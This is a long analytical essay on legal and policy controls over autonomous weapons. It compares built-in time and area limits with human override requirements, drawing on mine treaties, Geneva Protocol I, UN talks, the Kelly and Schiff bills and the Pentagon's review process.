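The default matters most when the link is down. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones continue to the target on their own if jamming cuts off the pilot in the last kilometer. Under the US rule, a drone could do the same at 14:10, when it is still within its limits, because losing the link does not by itself trigger the stop-or-ask rule.

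At 14:20 the drone can no longer attack, because the rule then requires an operator's input and the drone has no link through which to get it. No default other than stopping works. A second computer cannot supply the input, since an operator has to be a person. The drone could hold its attack and circle while waiting for the link to return, but if it never does, the drone comes down when its battery runs out, so waiting only postpones the stop.

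Even permission in advance, the cleverest alternative to stopping, is not additional input, because the commander gives it before the drone runs late. If the commander tells the staff before launch that the drone may take ten more minutes when it cannot reach anyone, then the intended limit was 14:30 all along. At 14:30 the drone faces the same choice again, and only stopping meets the rule.

An enemy who knows the default can also exploit it. The launcher's crew could use decoys to delay the drone until 14:20 while jamming its request for more time. Still, a drone that stops only when its time is up is much harder to defeat than one that stops whenever it loses contact, which any jammer could turn away at once. The main practical attraction of built-in control is that it works when a person's command cannot get through, provided the mechanism itself does not fail.

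### Time limits in the treaties of 1907 and 1996

Law has relied on weapons to disarm themselves for more than a century. In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague concluded that they could not ban naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and settled for restrictions. They signed Hague Convention VIII, which the US State Department reproduces in full. Its first article forbids three things:

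- laying unanchored mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them
- laying anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- using torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target

The drifting mine is an early and close parallel to the drone with a lost link, because its timer starts when human control ends and it becomes harmless by default. The other two rules resemble an area limit and a condition, since a mine that has broken loose has left the place its user chose, and a torpedo that has missed no longer has the target that justified firing it.

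The convention was legally weak. It applies only if every country in the war has joined it. Countries without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". For anchored mines that stay in place, the parties promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) records that the United States ratified the convention in 1909 and that it took effect in January 1910. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, it has never strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced customary law on sea mines.

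The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, limits how often the mechanisms that disable land mines may fail. Anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by artillery or aircraft must have two such mechanisms. The first makes the mine destroy itself, and no more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. The second is a backup called self-deactivation, which permanently disables the mine when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work after 120 days.

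Out of 10,000 mines, then, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its standard, the backup has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000 mines, so it can fail at most 1 percent of the time. Designers can hope for such reliability because a battery runs flat without a signal or a command. The same principle would suit a drone, whose warhead could stay armed only while a small dedicated battery lasts. Even if the drone's clock broke, the warhead would eventually disarm.

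Mines that soldiers lay by hand have to meet the same standards. The main exception is that soldiers may use mines without these mechanisms if they mark and fence the area, monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before they leave. The negotiators accepted either human guards or built-in limits. Supporters of built-in control want something close to this for autonomous weapons, and it is probably their best legal precedent.

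The protocol has limits as a precedent, though. It let countries put off meeting the standards for up to nine years for mines they already had. It also allows a great many mines to stay live for a month in places where civilians may walk. Most countries later decided this was not good enough and joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves. The United States has not joined. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so the stop-or-ask rule does not cover the weapons that have a numerical standard for stopping on time. The directive contains no equivalent of the 10 percent or one-in-1,000 standards.

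### Choosing the length of the timer

A short timer makes the drone abandon attacks that the commander would still have wanted, while a long one may let it attack after the situation has changed. In an invented example of this tradeoff, an army sends out 1,600 drones over the course of a war, each against a different launcher. Every ten minutes, half of the drones still searching find their launcher and strike it. Civilians may have arrived near the launcher by then, and the drones cannot detect them. As the original reconnaissance gets older, the chance that civilians are there during a strike rises from 1 percent in the first ten minutes to 5, 15 and then 40 percent in the next three ten-minute periods.

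| Minutes after launch | Strikes | Civilians present | No civilians present | Good strikes for each bad one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 800 | 8 | 792 | 99 |
| 10–20 | 400 | 20 | 380 | 19 |
| 20–30 | 200 | 30 | 170 | about 6 |
| 30–40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

With a 20-minute timer, drones make 1,172 good strikes and 28 bad ones, and 400 drones never strike. Extending the timer to 40 minutes adds 230 good strikes and 70 bad ones. This is a poor exchange, especially in the last ten minutes, when two out of five strikes hit civilians. The overall average obscures this because 93 percent of all strikes with the 40-minute timer are good.

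The commander should therefore look at the next few minutes and not at the total. Let *p* be the chance that the situation has changed by then, *V* the value of a good strike, and *C* the cost of a bad one. Letting the drone continue is worthwhile only while

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If one bad strike does as much harm as ten good ones do good, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the example, the timer should run for 20 minutes, because the chance of a bad strike is 5 percent just before that point and 15 percent just after. The formula does not include how quickly the drones find their targets. A slow search does not justify a longer timer, because the reconnaissance still goes out of date.

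No formula can replace the legal judgment about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and few commanders would want to put a number on *C*. But anyone who sets a timer makes this trade implicitly, and how fast the situation changes is a better basis for it than how long the battery lasts.

A short timer has far fewer drawbacks when the link works. The 400 drones still searching after 20 minutes could each send a request for more time, and an operator could check the road and approve the requests where it is empty. But if the timer is too short, the requests pile up. An operator who has to answer one every minute may start approving them by reflex, which the US government itself says involves little judgment. When the enemy jams the link, the operator can't extend the timer and the original setting stands. The commander has to choose that setting before knowing which situation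 the drone will face.

### Changes that nobody planned for

Designers cannot foresee every way in which a battlefield may change, but they do not have to, because a timer set to 14:20 prevents every later strike, whatever has happened. Before 14:20, though, the timer gives no protection, because it cannot cancel an order early. In its 2018 paper, the United States accepts that an attack on an authorized target could be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after authorization, for instance because the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire, and it cites the timing rule in response. (This is a broader reading than the directive's glossary suggests, since the definition there does not mention time.) Yet if the ceasefire begins at 14:12 and the drone is out of contact, the drone could still attack for another eight minutes.

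Supporters can answer that armed forces already accept this risk. Horowitz points out to Schneider that nobody supervises a radar-homing missile after launch, even though the radar might turn out to be on top of a school or a hospital. That is true, but it is evidence that militaries accept the risk, not that the risk is small. The comparison also becomes weaker as weapons get more freedom. The pilot who fires that missile believes that a particular radar is there. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also envisages weapons that select targets the commander did not know about when activating them. Nobody could have checked the circumstances of such a target before launch, because the commander had no particular target in mind.

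Horowitz and Scharre both recognize limits of this kind. They identify a new danger, that a single failure in an autonomous weapon could lead to attacks on many wrong targets. In a 2016 brief for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Kelley Sayler wrote that weapons free to choose targets over a wide area raise new legal, ethical and safety questions. Horowitz thinks autonomy is easier to justify on "cleaner" battlefields, and expects that an autonomous tank would need a good deal of human oversight. The case for built-in control is therefore more convincing for a missile that spends a minute over open sea among warships than for a drone that spends an hour over a town.

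Even *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary by critics of autonomous weapons, acknowledges that human supervision is not a cure-all either. A well-chosen built-in limit may be the only control possible for the defensive gun with five seconds to fire.

Another objection is that a timer has no information about why the commander chose the deadline. The same problem arises under the 1996 protocol, which calls for scattered anti-vehicle mines to have, where feasible, a backup that makes them stop working when they no longer serve "the military purpose" for which an army placed them. A battery cannot detect when that purpose has ended, so someone has to guess how long the purpose will last and choose a battery that will run out at about that time.

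Combining limits helps. A commander worried about a convoy at 14:10 can set the timer to 14:00, draw the boundary to exclude the road, and have the drone break off if it detects vehicles. If the convoy comes early, the last two limits may still protect it. But the commander chooses all three settings before launch, and they stay the same even if the reasons for them change afterward.

Machine learning poses a harder problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the urgent issue is the use of modern machine learning in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded systems faced, rather than autonomy itself. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, follows fixed rules against missiles and aircraft near a ship. Software trained on thousands of pictures to recognize tanks may fail in ways its designers did not expect, for example when snow covers the tanks or their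 crews weld metal cages on top.

The Department of Defense tries to deal with this through testing. The 2023 directive requires every program to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". For weapons that go through senior review, officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data and how forces use the weapon, and that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly. These measures may improve the next mission, but they cannot correct a drone already in the air and out of contact.

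Designers can put the timer and the boundary in a simple circuit, separate from the learned software, that disarms the warhead at 14:20 or outside the boundary regardless of the image-recognition software's output. The drone might still hit the wrong vehicle, but not at 14:30 or in the next valley. Designers can't separate the check just before the dive in this way, because it needs the software to recognize the launcher and anything near it. Detecting changes within the twenty minutes therefore depends on the least predictable part of the drone.

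Horowitz shares some of this concern. In the March 2026 interview with Schneider, he doubted that weapons running on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would pass the Pentagon's review. One reason was the difficulty of working out how to test such models for safety-critical uses, which more capable models do not automatically solve.

In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States repeated its view that the legal issue is how people use a weapon and "what they expect it to do", not how sophisticated the machine is. For machine-learning software, those expectations rest mostly on tests. If the weapon meets conditions the testers left out, the commander had little basis for predicting its behavior, and nobody can correct the mistake once the weapon is out of contact.

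## The case that a human must be able to step in

Supporters of human override want a person to be able to call off the drone's attack before its timer runs out at 14:20 if, for instance, a ceasefire has begun or a bus has broken down next to the missile launcher. Few ask for a person to steer every munition. Most also want limits set before launch, but they doubt that such limits are enough, and they argue that the law of war already favors keeping a way to intervene.

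### The duty to call off an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the closest thing in law to a duty to override. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special legal protection, as hospitals do, or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

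Lateness alone does not trigger this duty. If the drone destroys the right launcher at 14:50 on an empty road, it breaks the US stop-or-ask rule but not Article 57. If a civilian convoy pulls up beside the launcher at 14:10, the US rule does not apply because the drone is on time, but the law may still require someone to call off the attack.

The article does not specify who must cancel the attack, or to whom the problem must become apparent. The answer is obvious for a bomber crew but not for a drone out of contact, because its camera may record the convoy without any human seeing it. Lawyers can read the duty strictly or leniently.

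On the strict reading, an attacker must keep some means of canceling an attack. Otherwise a commander could escape the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall, or by making sure that nobody is watching. The wording of Article 57 gives this reading some support. Its paragraph on planning an attack twice limits its demands to what is "feasible", but the next paragraph, which contains the duty to cancel, has no such limit. The article also opens by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians, which suggests a duty that continues after launch.

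On the lenient reading, the duty binds only people who are able to cancel an attack. The United Kingdom took this position when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty covers only those with the authority and the practical possibility to call off the attack. In the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all countries, the duty is likewise to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. Armies have also fired shells and unguided rockets for as long as the treaty has existed, and other governments have not concluded that a shell is unlawful because the gunner cannot call it back.

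Taken literally, the strict reading would outlaw artillery shells. But the lenient reading would make the duty nearly worthless if lawyers judged feasibility only after launch, because a commander can't intervene after launching a weapon that has no radio. Article 57 also covers the commander's decision before launch, since it requires whoever plans an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians.

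Suppose a commander has two drones, only one of which accepts a stop command, and the launcher stands next to a market that will open sometime in the next hour. The rule on choosing weapons favors the drone that accepts the command. If only the other drone is available, the commander can shorten its timer, wait, or find another way to attack. The most defensible view of the law is probably that commanders have no general duty to keep an override but often have reason to prefer a weapon that has one. That reason is stronger the longer the weapon flies and the more civilians are nearby.

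Software could cancel some attacks, for example when the object in front of the drone is a bus, but a person would still have to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and in 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that he would not submit it for approval. Article 57(2)(b) therefore does not bind the United States as treaty law. The US government still accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions and must not launch attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm, so its position is close to the lenient reading. Many of its allies have joined the protocol, so in a joint operation two countries firing the same weapon could have different legal duties.

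### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those whose effects users cannot understand and predict well enough, and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on duration, area, scale and types of target, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants humans to supervise these weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

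In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) said it aims "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones. In an August working paper on what a treaty should contain, the ICRC (2026) proposed allowing autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature. Such weapons could attack a missile launcher, but not a house that soldiers are using as a command post. This limit would remove one of the main dangers of a late attack, that the target has stopped being a military objective. Different people may still be near the launcher by the time of a late attack, which is one reason to want supervision as well.

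The ICRC calls for both supervision and built-in limits, and in practice each makes the other easier. One operator can watch one drone over a few square kilometers for twenty minutes. Watching thirty drones over a whole province for six hours is much harder, even with a perfect radio link. But "timely" intervention has the same weakness as the US standard of stopping a weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Both set the right goal but don't establish how many seconds a person needs.

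Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic base their case on "meaningful human control". They want a treaty that bans weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, bans autonomous weapons that target people, and requires meaningful control over all others. In its review of the 2023 US directive, Human Rights Watch objected that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control". It argued that the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An operator who sees the convoy at minute eighteen but cannot stop the drone can exercise only the judgment.

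A Pentagon official told campaigners in 2023 that the drafters had removed the word "control" for "technical accuracy", because people kept asking what it meant and how it differed from judgment. The explanation has some merit, since "meaningful" control is hardly more precise than an "appropriate" level of judgment, which Human Rights Watch complains nobody has explained. A person with two seconds to veto a strike has some control, but lawyers could disagree about whether it is meaningful.

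The deeper disagreement is about the consequences of not firing. Under the directive's glossary, minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging is sometimes right, for instance when a weapon operates without meaningful control. But it accepts that an exemption from senior review "may be legitimate" for systems that defend against sudden attacks by firing at objects rather than people.

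### The UN text and the Geneva decision

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the 1996 protocol on land mines. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems has drafted possible elements of an agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Because this definition depends on what the weapon can do, adding an override does not take a weapon out of the category. A ship's gun that can do all three things by itself still falls within it, even if an officer can switch the gun off. The draft was provisional, since the group had agreed that nothing was settled until everything was.

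In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. The report sets no maximum duration and leaves each government to decide when limits are necessary. A duty to ensure that humans can stop a weapon after launch is more contentious. At the 2025 talks, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed even the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

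The legal force of the text is also in dispute. One part, Box IV, opened by introducing its measures as coming "in addition to" states' legal obligations. At the March 2026 session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to this opening and, in its statement *Box IV* (2026), asked the group to delete those words so that the measures could become requirements. With the words in place, a government could support every measure in the box and still deny that it had accepted any new legal duty.

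By August the ICRC (2026) considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations and urged governments to preserve its elements. According to a UN transcript, the chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. The convention's review conference in November then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Supporters had some diplomatic momentum. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that seven countries had asked for twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, the committee's incoming chair, proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

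But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. On November 21 the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

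So even a firm clause on human intervention might end up in a document that binds nobody. In a paper published before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that willing countries should, if necessary, negotiate elsewhere, at a conference open to all states. Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Negotiating that way would probably produce a stronger text, but the United States and Russia could decline to join.

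### How much Senator Kelly's bill gives back

In the United States, supporters of an override have turned to Congress. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that autonomous weapons include mechanisms for commanders or operators "to intervene in or terminate the use of force" during a mission. The current directive requires such mechanisms only for operator-supervised weapons, so the change looks large, but two qualifying phrases make it much smaller.

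The Secretary has to meet the requirement only "to the maximum extent practicable". This is the lesser concession, and a common one in American statutes. It limits how much effort the law demands. The Secretary can leave out a radio receiver that would make a small drone too heavy to fly, but leaving it out is much harder to defend if it would add a little to the price and delay the program by a month, because "maximum" means more than convenient.

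The mechanisms are also required only "when appropriate given system design". This phrase may allow a design choice to remove a legal requirement that would normally shape the design. If a contractor left the receiver out of a missile to save money, officials could reason that intervention is not appropriate for a missile that cannot receive commands, and conclude that the missile complies.

A stricter official could take "system design" to mean the kind of weapon, not the parts a contractor included. On that view, a gun with five seconds to fire might not need the mechanism, but a drone that flies for an hour would. The word "appropriate" supports this interpretation, since the drafters could have written "where the design allows". But the bill does not specify who decides what is appropriate or require that person to record reasons.

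The bill would require all these weapons to allow "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. Because of the "or", a program office could claim that an operator who can only watch meets that part of the definition.

The bill also calls for fail-safe mechanisms "to enable manual control" when an enemy jams the weapon, but only where practicable and appropriate. Jamming takes manual control away from a remote operator, so a designer would need a second link that the enemy had not jammed. For a single-use munition, a second link may not be practicable, and an official may not consider it appropriate.

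The remaining requirements mostly concern checking and record-keeping. The duties to give operators enough information to oversee the weapon and to keep records of target selection and operator actions are qualified only by the word "practicable". The Pentagon's chief weapons tester would have to certify any weapon able to select and engage targets without supervision before the Pentagon could field it. A separate team would attack the weapon in realistic conditions, including jamming, false signals and broken communications. The tester could still certify a missile that nobody can recall, but an official outside the program would have to approve that choice.

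Kelly would also create a repository of incidents. Staff would have to report cases in which a weapon selected targets "inconsistent with commander intent", even if it never fired. If the commander's intent included the time, this requirement might cover late strikes on the right target, which the directive's definition of an unintended engagement leaves out.

### A stricter stop in S. 4697

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, S. 4697, is tougher on timing than the current directive. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use artificial intelligence to choose, recommend or attack targets. Each weapon would have to complete its engagements within a "designated" timeframe and area and against a designated set of targets, so somebody would have to set those limits. The directive refers only to what commanders and operators intended, which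 nobody has to write down.

If a weapon cannot meet its limits, it must terminate the engagement, and no one may restart preparations until both the operator and the commander have evaluated what was deficient and recommended changes. This process sounds more like a review at headquarters than a quick exchange with a drone in flight.

Yet Schiff's bill also lets a person extend a weapon's time limit by explicit authorization. Together, the two provisions make the timing of a request very important. If a drone sends a request for ten more minutes at 14:18, its operator could grant it. By 14:21 the drone would already have failed to meet its limits, so it would have to break off and wait for the evaluation. Those three minutes could determine whether the infantry company about to leave cover in front of a launcher gets help. Designers would have a good reason to make weapons send requests early,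 which would also give operators more warning.

The bill is less exact about human override. Trained operators must have clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", and must receive feedback on the weapon's status in real or near-real time. The word "all" goes further than the directive, but the bill sets no deadline for a stop command to take effect. Testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment, so the Pentagon could omit that check.

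Schiff's bill, S. 4697, would restore and extend a rule on lost communications that the Pentagon dropped in 2023. An armed drone that lost contact could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. The 2012 rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons. The bill would apply it to autonomous weapons too, where it would make a difference.

Schiff's bill exempts some defensive systems when there is too little time for a person to authorize each shot, provided that nobody could reasonably foresee death or serious injury. The exemption covers systems used only against incoming munitions, such as rockets and missiles, and "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters presumably meant defenses against drones, but the text exempts the drones themselves when those conditions are met, which is a strange ambiguity in a bill about human authority over weapons. The condition about death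 and injury would still keep most armed drones from qualifying.

The bill's strongest provision covers weapons already in service. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Secretary would then have 180 days to review every covered weapon in use. If the Secretary could not attest that a weapon complied, the department would have to stop using it immediately. The department could therefore have to withdraw a weapon because it lacks a stop procedure, which gives commanders and manufacturers a strong reason to oppose the bill.

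The Senate referred S. 4697 to its Armed Services Committee on June 8. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, expires and must be reintroduced. That includes Kelly's bill as a standalone measure, although parts of it have advanced further in other legislation.

### The annual defense bill

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the National Defense Authorization Act as one of the few bills that Congress treats as must-pass every year. That makes it the most realistic way to require an override by law. The Senate committee's June draft for fiscal year 2027 largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted that text, and the draft also includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

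The strength of the committee's requirement for "methods for intervention or termination", as the Arms Control Association summarizes it, depends on the surrounding wording. Under Kelly's two qualifiers, a contractor could still build a missile that nobody can recall and argue that its design exempts it from the requirement. If the qualifiers were removed, the Pentagon would have to add a stop command to many weapons or ask Congress for exceptions. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's chief weapons tester to ensure that systems work against realistic enemies, although the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

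The House committee's lighter June version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. This does not require a stop command, but it might create some pressure for one, because it makes little sense to name an officer responsible for terminating an attack if that officer has no way to do so. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft did not directly address the Pentagon's existing power to waive its review of new weapons.

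The negotiated text that the Senate committee released on December 8 replaces both June drafts, neither of which is law. Any requirement for human intervention depends on the wording of the negotiated text.

### Five seconds to decide

None of these bills specifies a minimum decision time in seconds. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a five-second minimum, based on research into how quickly people make sense of a new situation. ARI wrote that people cannot build even a minimal understanding of what is happening in less than about three seconds. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less.

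The studies ARI cites for these numbers include a laboratory experiment on drivers of automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friendly forces from enemies. Neither tested a person supervising a drone over a town. ARI also writes that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, operators cannot process and override a recommendation in time, so there is no longer a meaningful difference between automatic and manual operation. If that is right, five seconds will often be too few. ARI responds that five seconds is a minimum, at the lower end of the time that makes judgment possible, and that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

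A better argument for the number is that it would put the burden of justification on anyone who wants to remove human approval. Today a program can build a fully autonomous weapon if senior officials approve it. Under ARI's rule, human approval of each attack would be the default, and removing it would require a waiver or an exemption. Even an imperfect number can set that default, just as a speed limit can be useful on a road where the ideal speed varies with the weather.

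Operational commanders could waive the window when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. ARI compares this to existing notification rules for nuclear posture, cyber operations and covert action. This waiver addresses urgency in combat, unlike the Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need. Commanders will most want to waive the window in fast, confused fighting, where a mistaken attack is also most likely. Notification may discourage careless waivers, but it comes too late to protect the people a drone has attacked. The waiver's effect would depend heavily on whether it covered a single mission or an entire campaign.

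The exemption for time-critical defense needs a firm boundary because many weapons can be described as defensive. A drone that hunts launchers before they can fire at friendly troops is defensive in a sense, but it may have twenty minutes to act.

Congress would also have to decide what happens if no one responds within the five seconds. If the window is only a chance to veto, the weapon attacks unless someone stops it, and a jammed link would mean the safeguard only delays the attack. If the weapon needs approval, it can't attack without a response. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which implies approval, but a statute would have to be explicit about this.

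### When the enemy jams the link

The main objection to any mandatory override is that if a weapon needs a working link to get approval for an attack, the enemy can stop it with a jammer. ARI itself calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, and describes autonomy in that situation as the difference between a platform that continues its mission and "one that goes inert". An enemy may also forge commands over the link or trace the weapon's transmissions to find it.

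How serious these risks are depends on what the link carries. A drone has to transmit to send video, which can reveal its position, but it can receive a stop command without transmitting. A link that carries only stop commands is therefore harder to detect, but it gives the operator no view from the drone. The operator would have to hear about the ceasefire over another radio, or see the bus through another drone's camera.

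Forgery is also less dangerous on a channel that carries only stop orders. A forged order to stop wastes a munition, while a forged order to attack something else could kill people. The ship's gun is an exception because a forged stop order could let a missile through, which is another reason to treat close defense separately, as Kelly, Schiff and ARI all do in some form.

None of this overcomes jamming. Advocates answer that armed forces should not use a weapon where nobody can supervise it, or should limit it so tightly that little can change before it finishes. The ICRC's limits on targets, time, area and the presence of civilians serve the same purpose when contact is uncertain. ARI argues that the lack of a communications link is the reason both to want autonomy and to fear it, since the human fail-safe is lost along with the link.

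The proposals would affect the drone with the 14:20 deadline in different ways. Suppose the enemy jams the drone's link at 14:10 and the drone finds a launcher at 14:12. An operator may have chosen that launcher before the drone took off, or may have sent the drone to look for any launcher in the area.

| Rule | Operator selected this launcher: may the drone attack? | Drone is looking for any launcher: may it attack? |
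| --- | --- | --- |
| Current US directive | Yes, until 14:20 | Yes, until 14:20 |
| Kelly's bill | Yes, if officials judge that its design does not call for an override | Yes, on the same condition |
| Schiff's bill | Yes, until 14:20 | No |
| ARI's five-second rule, if it requires approval | Probably, since a person has already selected the target | No, unless a commander has waived the rule |

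The most useful rule is in Schiff's bill, which lets a drone finish an attack on a target that a person chose but not go on to search for its own targets. This would permit attacks like those of the Ukrainian drones that fly the last kilometer alone after jamming cuts off the pilot. The rule still does not protect the convoy if it arrives beside the selected launcher after the link fails. A short timer and a check for nearby vehicles would reduce that danger but not remove it.

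The advocates' rule against using weapons that nobody can supervise has real military drawbacks. Where jamming is constant, it may mean hardly using autonomous weapons, while an enemy who accepts no such rule keeps attacking. Commanders may also have to use worse weapons instead. An artillery barrage on the launcher needs no communications link, but nobody can recall the shells, and they may damage the surrounding street more than one drone would.

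Advocates of human override and defenders of built-in control are often close to agreeing. Both could accept a missile that searches for one minute over open sea among warships, since a supervisor would have little to notice and almost no time to act. A drone that will spend twenty minutes over a public road under heavy jamming is harder to agree on. A defender of built-in control might launch it with a carefully set timer and boundary, while an advocate of human override would wait until someone could watch the road. Alternatively, the advocate would limit the drone to so few minutes that the commander's last look at the road would still give a fair idea of who was on it.

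## What an urgent-need waiver removes and what it leaves

Defenders of built-in control and advocates of human override both rely on the drone's timer, so someone has to check that it works. For most weapons, the people who build, test and buy them do this. Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt classes must also go through the senior review, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it for "urgent military need".

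### Who approves a weapon and what they check

Under the 2023 Department of Defense directive, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first approval, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them.

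In a major program, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. In a smaller one, it starts after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier, and Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover them, according to Breaking Defense. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, even if it is officially a prototype, so a service needs the second approval before it sends a drone to war, whether or not it calls the drone an experiment.

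The officials have a different list of things to verify each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Training, procedures and controls have proved that they allow for it |
| Time and area limits | The design keeps to them, or the weapon stops or obtains input | Not listed |
| Risks to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for them | Not listed separately |
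| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct it quickly |
| Training and controls | Not listed | Operators understand the weapon and can switch its functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
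| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The stop-or-ask rule appears only among the checks before development, when the weapon is still a design. Once the drone is built, no check on the list requires officials to find out whether its timer works. The 2012 directive had the same gap.

The gap may be small in practice, because the directive's general policy already requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps to its time limit, and a careful official would ask for those results before approving the weapon for use. But an official can complete the list without asking for them, and a drone's software can change a lot in the years between the two approvals.

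The gap is wider for weapons the Pentagon buys ready-made. The directive requires both approvals when the department develops and then fields a weapon. If a company has developed a drone with its own money, there may be no formal development for officials to approve, and the drone would arguably go straight to the fielding review. No senior official would then have to verify the stop-or-ask rule. This matters more as the Pentagon buys more commercial technology, which the White House memorandum of June 2026 encourages.

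### Weapons that skip the review

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are one, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming, are another. The remaining two are defensive, and they can destroy things:

- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or vehicles with people in them from "time-critical or saturation attacks"
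- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels already deployed on operations

Both may select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). The directive therefore addresses urgency in combat in the first of these exemptions, not in the waiver.

The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it does not require the attack to be time-critical. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" made the exemption broad, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has a gun to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior official having approved it. The exemption does not cover targeting people, but it would still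 allow attacks on tanks with people inside.

The 2023 revision also exempted networked defenses, in which the supervisor and the weapon can be in different places. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may keep firing after the network fails and nobody can see what it is doing. But the glossary implies that operators must be able to stop it even when communications fail. A defense that keeps firing after its supervisor loses contact arguably no longer fits the exemption and should have gone through the review.

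A program has to document why its weapon is exempt, but the directive is vague about who decides this. The working group gives advice only if a service asks for it. Human Rights Watch has asked the Pentagon to clarify who is responsible.

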